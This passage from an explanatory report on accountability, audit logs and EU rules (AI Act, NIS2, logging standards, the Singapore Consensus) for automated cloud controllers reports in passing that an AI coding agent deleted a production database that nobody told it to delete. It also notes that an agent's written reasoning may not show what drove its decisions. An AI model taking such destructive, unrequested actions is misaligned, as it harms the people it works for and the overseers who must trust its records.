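An auditor should therefore ask whether a case was unforeseen or whether the company had foreseen it but its rules did not cover it. Railway had already decided that deletions should be reversible, since its website allowed 48 hours to undo them, but it had not applied that decision to direct commands. The collapse of AWS's lease system is closer to a case nobody foresaw. Adding rules works well for cases like Railway's, because somebody can search for other routes that lack the same protection. For unforeseen cases, a company needs ways to notice harm whatever its cause, and people who can step in. In the shop, a simple reactive rule would have raised the number of replicas to 19 once the measured load was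 127 requests a second on each, however wrong the forecast was. Customers would still have had slow pages until the new replicas started.

### Who answers for the gap

A log of policy checks can show who owns each rule, but a missing rule has no entry and no owner. The shop's head of operations could truthfully say that both rules worked as approved, and the engineers who built the forecaster could truthfully say that it stayed within the policy.

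The parties to the real incidents disagreed along similar lines. GeekWire observed that the Kiro story spread as an example of the question of who, or what, is responsible when an agent's action goes wrong. Amazon held the user responsible. Crane blamed Cursor for guardrails that failed and Railway for its tokens, backups and lack of a confirmation step, but deferred the question of the model's share of the blame. Abdelwahab accepted that Railway's design had played a part, but stressed that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such cases, lists Crane as a deployer of the system.

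Asking who could have prevented an incident, and what they knew at the time, is more useful than blaming "user error" or "AI error", each of which names only one cause. PocketOS left a powerful token where an agent could read it, although Crane writes that Railway gave no warning of what the token could do. Railway knew what its tokens could do and already had a safer way to delete data, so its share of the responsibility looks larger. Cursor could have stopped the command before it left the tool, if it had a check that covered commands to outside services. At Amazon, the person who configured the role made an error, but someone more senior had decided that access to production systems didn't need a second person's review.

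The company that gave the agent access can be held accountable in this sense, and so can the companies that supplied the model, the tool and the platform, each for the decisions it controlled. The agent can't be, because it can't pay compensation or lose its job, and its written confession didn't bind anyone.

A company can make this easier to settle by assigning an owner to every controller, as well as to every rule. The controller's owner would sign and date a statement that the rules are sufficient for it, listing the failures the owner considered. If the shop's list included "forecast too low during a sale", the auditor could ask the owner why a limit on removals seemed enough. If the list left it out, the auditor could ask whether earlier forecasts had been too low during sales, and who had seen those figures.

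## What law and audit standards require

Current rules mostly reflect the first of the four views, which is to keep records. European law requires some AI systems to log events automatically and cloud companies to log activity on their networks. The rules put less emphasis on written policy and even less on explanations, and none of the main ones requires a controller that people can read. Many of the duties would not apply to an ordinary autoscaler, because lawmakers wrote them to keep people safe or to catch intruders, not to explain performance problems.

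### Safety components and ordinary autoscalers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as AI systems used as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, which can include cloud services. A fixed formula written by people, such as the standard Kubernetes autoscaler's, is generally not an AI system under the Act, so companies have a small legal incentive to use such controllers. The shop's learned forecaster is probably an AI system, so the remaining question is whether it is a safety component.

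The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) define safety components as only those that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, for example by detecting or limiting a danger to people or property. Systems that only reduce costs or improve efficiency do not qualify. An EU country must also have officially identified the company using the system as critical, which might include a large cloud provider but almost certainly not a web shop.

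The European Commission's guidance page *Critical Infrastructure* classes a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as high-risk, but not one that predicts network load, which is much the same job as the shop's forecaster does. It also excludes a system that forecasts imbalances on an electricity grid. The Commission accepts that this system's errors could affect the stability of the grid and disrupt supply, but considers the link to any harm indirect. By that reasoning, an autoscaler would not be high-risk even if its mistake took a large service offline.

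The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, amends the AI Act. Under the amended Act, a system used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation is not a safety component. But a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component, even if its purpose is efficiency.

The second rule makes some autoscalers harder to classify. Suppose a city's emergency call service runs on the same cloud as the shop, and a learned autoscaler removes too many of the service's replicas, making an ambulance arrive late. The Commission's draft would probably exclude this autoscaler because it doesn't protect the physical infrastructure. But a lawyer could argue from the amended Act that its failure endangers health.

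The law firm Slaughter and May gives a similar example from product safety, where a system that makes a gas appliance burn more efficiently could be a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide. A controller that saves electricity by reducing a data centre's cooling might also qualify if a failure could start a fire.

The draft guidelines date from 19 May, before the amendment. According to Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. The guidelines are not legally binding, but national authorities will probably use them as a starting point.

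### Dates after the 2026 amendments

The amended EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply to any cloud controller yet. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the dates are fixed, so companies can't count on another postponement if technical standards are late.

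A system already in use on the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A fire controller that a private company installs in 2026 and never redesigns could therefore remain exempt from the duties indefinitely. Replacing it with a language model would presumably count as a significant change, but retraining it on newer data might not.

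### Logs, oversight and explanations under the AI Act

Suppose the shop's cloud provider is a critical entity and buys a learned fire controller, which then cuts the power to a hall of servers and takes the shop offline. If the high-risk duties applied, the controller would have to log events automatically throughout its lifetime, and the log would have to help people identify risks and monitor how the system works in use.

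The Act lists log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces on camera. The maker of the fire controller could therefore log every smoke reading or only the alarms. A log of only the alarms would show that the controller cut the power, but not the readings that led it to do so.

Both the maker and the company using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. The maker must also keep the technical documentation for ten years. Amazon keeps scaling activity for only six weeks and Kubernetes keeps event messages for only one hour, so a company that relied on either for a high-risk system would have to copy the entries elsewhere.

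The Act also requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They don't have to approve each action, which would be impractical for a fire controller. The design must also help them stay aware that they may rely on the system too much, as many participants did when given explanations in the study by Nguyen and colleagues. These duties require some explanation of what the output means, but the maker could probably meet them with clear alarm codes and a good manual, without feature attribution.

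A separate article gives people a right to an explanation when a company uses a high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects them, such as refusing them a loan. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article expressly excludes critical infrastructure, so nobody affected by the power cut could use it. The shop's autoscaler is probably not high-risk, so the article probably doesn't cover it either.

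### Security logs under NIS2

The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, covers cloud providers of medium size and above whether or not they use AI. An implementing regulation from 2024 sets out what they should log where appropriate. The list includes:

- actions by administrative accounts
- changes to critical configuration files
- the use and performance of system resources
- the starting, stopping or pausing of a log

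Providers must back up these logs and protect them from unauthorised changes. They must also synchronise their systems' clocks where feasible, which would help an auditor put two controllers' actions on one timeline. Under the regulation, providers choose how long to keep the logs but must set the period in advance.

If the shop's autoscaler used an administrative account, the provider's log should contain the command that reduced the shop to 15 replicas. Records of resource use would show how busy those replicas then became. If the provider treated the removal limit as critical configuration, the log would also show whether anyone had changed it that day. But the list doesn't require the provider to keep the forecast of 1,200 or the version of the forecaster. These logs are meant to show whether an intruder removed the replicas, and the forecast would rarely help with that.

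NIS2 also requires a provider's management to approve its security measures, and the regulation requires a security policy that assigns responsibilities and gives the date of approval. An auditor could use these to find out who is responsible for a rule. But neither requirement makes the provider check every action against the policy, so a provider could comply without an enforcement point for its autoscalers.

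The shop itself probably has no duties under NIS2 if it sells only its own goods. The directive would cover it as an online marketplace if it let other traders sell on its site and was large enough.

### Unfinished logging standards

Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details that the AI Act leaves open. A harmonised standard is one that the EU has requested and then listed in its Official Journal. If a company follows one, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement.

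Two standards on logging are in preparation. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, sets out common requirements and an information model for recording events. The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers logging in its first part. In June, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one was open for comments. The project page for the German version, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, lists the international standard with a 2026 number.

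The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, lists only one published harmonised standard for high-risk systems. That standard covers quality management, so companies designing their logs still had no finished standard that would give them a legal presumption of conformity.

According to VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, the European draft distinguishes changes inside an AI system, such as its performance, from changes outside it, such as its users or environment. For the shop, a run of poor forecasts would be an internal change and a sale would be an external one. Companies choose which events to log as part of their risk management, so a company might log both if it considers slow pages a serious risk, or neither if it considers them a minor nuisance. The standards can make logs more consistent, but an auditor will still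 have to read the risk assessment to understand why an event wasn't logged.

### The Cloud Security Alliance's audit guidelines

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes voluntary security controls. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) describe how auditors should check a provider against the Alliance's AI controls. The guidelines call for an independent audit at least once a year and further audits when risks change.

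Some of the checks concern automated decisions. In one, the auditor confirms that people can see the automatic repairs a system makes when a measurement crosses a threshold, for example when one customer's resource use is unusual. In others, the auditor tests policy as code that finds and fixes insecure settings, and looks for the repairs in the audit logs. This supports policy checks more than the AI Act does, because the auditor tests the rules themselves.

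The checks are still mainly about security. An auditor following them might confirm that the shop's removal limit existed and worked in a test, and that the log showed removals. The auditor would probably examine only a sample of actions, and might miss the one from ten past three. The checks also don't require the auditor to judge whether a 25% limit was sensible, so the shop could pass its audit and still have the same overload the following week.

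### Reasoning traces in the Singapore Consensus

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, published in July, comes from a meeting of researchers, AI companies and government institutes and is not law. Its companion report on agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists ten principles. One is auditability, which means that authorised people should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during its work and afterwards.

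They ask developers to log an agent's inputs, its tool calls with their parameters, the outputs and the outcomes. They also ask for "reasoning traces" that show how the agent divided up its goal, which plans it rejected and how the information it retrieved influenced its decisions. Companies that use agents should make the logs tamper-evident and set up alerts based on them. If several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating software has to keep the agents' records consistent.

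The shop's log might show that the operations agent rejected a plan to keep all 20 replicas because keeping them would cost too much. The engineers in the Stuttgart workshop wanted this kind of information about alternatives. But a developer can record only the reasons the model writes down, which may not be what drove the decision. Google's guidance, which Bengio and colleagues cite, calls for intermediate reasoning steps only where feasible.

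They also write that regulators across countries are converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct a chain of decisions. This goes further than the AI Act's article on logging, which requires automatic logs but doesn't mention tamper-evidence or specify what a reconstruction would need.

Another part of the companion report supports policy checks more directly. It cites OWASP, a software security organisation, which recommends checking every sensitive tool call against a rule written as code so that a faulty agent can't set off failures in others.

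### What the operator would have to keep

The table applies each set of rules to the afternoon when the shop went from 20 replicas to 15.

| Rules | Do they cover the shop's autoscaler? | What the operator would keep |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Probably not | Nothing specific; for a high-risk system, logs of events relevant to risk, for at least six months |
| NIS2 and its 2024 regulation | They cover the cloud provider, usually not the shop | The command to remove five replicas, resource use and perhaps changes to the limit, for a period the provider sets |
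| Draft logging standards | Only if a company chooses to follow them | Events its risk assessment selects, perhaps including large forecast errors |
| Cloud Security Alliance guidelines | Only if the provider chooses such an audit | Evidence that people can see automated actions and that coded rules work |
| Singapore Consensus | Not binding, and written for agents | Inputs, tool calls, outcomes and written reasoning |

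Only the Singapore list would clearly include the measurements behind the decision and the original request for 12 replicas, and only if an agent had made the decision. A company that wants a full decision record for its forecaster will mostly be creating it voluntarily.

### Who could see the records

The shop, as the cloud provider's customer, has few legal rights to the provider's logs. NIS2 requires providers to tell customers, where appropriate, about serious incidents likely to affect their service, but the notice needn't include the decision record. The shop can see what the provider's console shows and anything its contract promises. The shop's own customers would see only slow pages. The Singapore Consensus would give users of agents more access, because it calls for developers to build an interface where users can inspect what an agent did on their behalf.

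An outside auditor's access depends on who ordered the audit. Under the AI Act, the maker of a high-risk system for critical infrastructure assesses its own compliance, so no outside auditor has to examine the fire controller before it goes into use. Under NIS2, an authority can order an independent security audit of a cloud provider. In a voluntary audit, the auditor works within a scope agreed with the provider. The shop would therefore benefit from asking for access to decision records in its contract, before an outage occurs.

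Regulators can see the most, because authorities under NIS2 can inspect a provider and demand data and documents. Providers also have to report serious incidents, for example when a cloud service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. The first warning is due within 24 hours, and a later report has to give the likely root cause. An outage like DynamoDB's would probably qualify if it happened in a European region. A few hours of slow service for one shop would not, so the provider would not have to report the root cause.

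Under the AI Act, authorities can demand a high-risk system's documentation and logs. The 2026 amendments give further powers to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that mainly supervises AI systems built by the same company as the general-purpose model inside them. An operations agent that a cloud provider built on its own language model might be such a system. According to the European Parliament and Council, the AI Office can order a company to give access to the system and explain it, appoint outside auditors, and charge the company a penalty for each day it fails to answer a formal demand for information. These powers come closer to a right to an explanation than anything the shop has, but only the regulator can use them.

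The AI Office has five years from an infringement to use these powers, but the Act requires companies to keep logs for a minimum of only six months. The Office can order a company to retain data needed for an investigation, but if a problem came to light a year after the decision, the company might already have lawfully deleted the only record of what its controller did.
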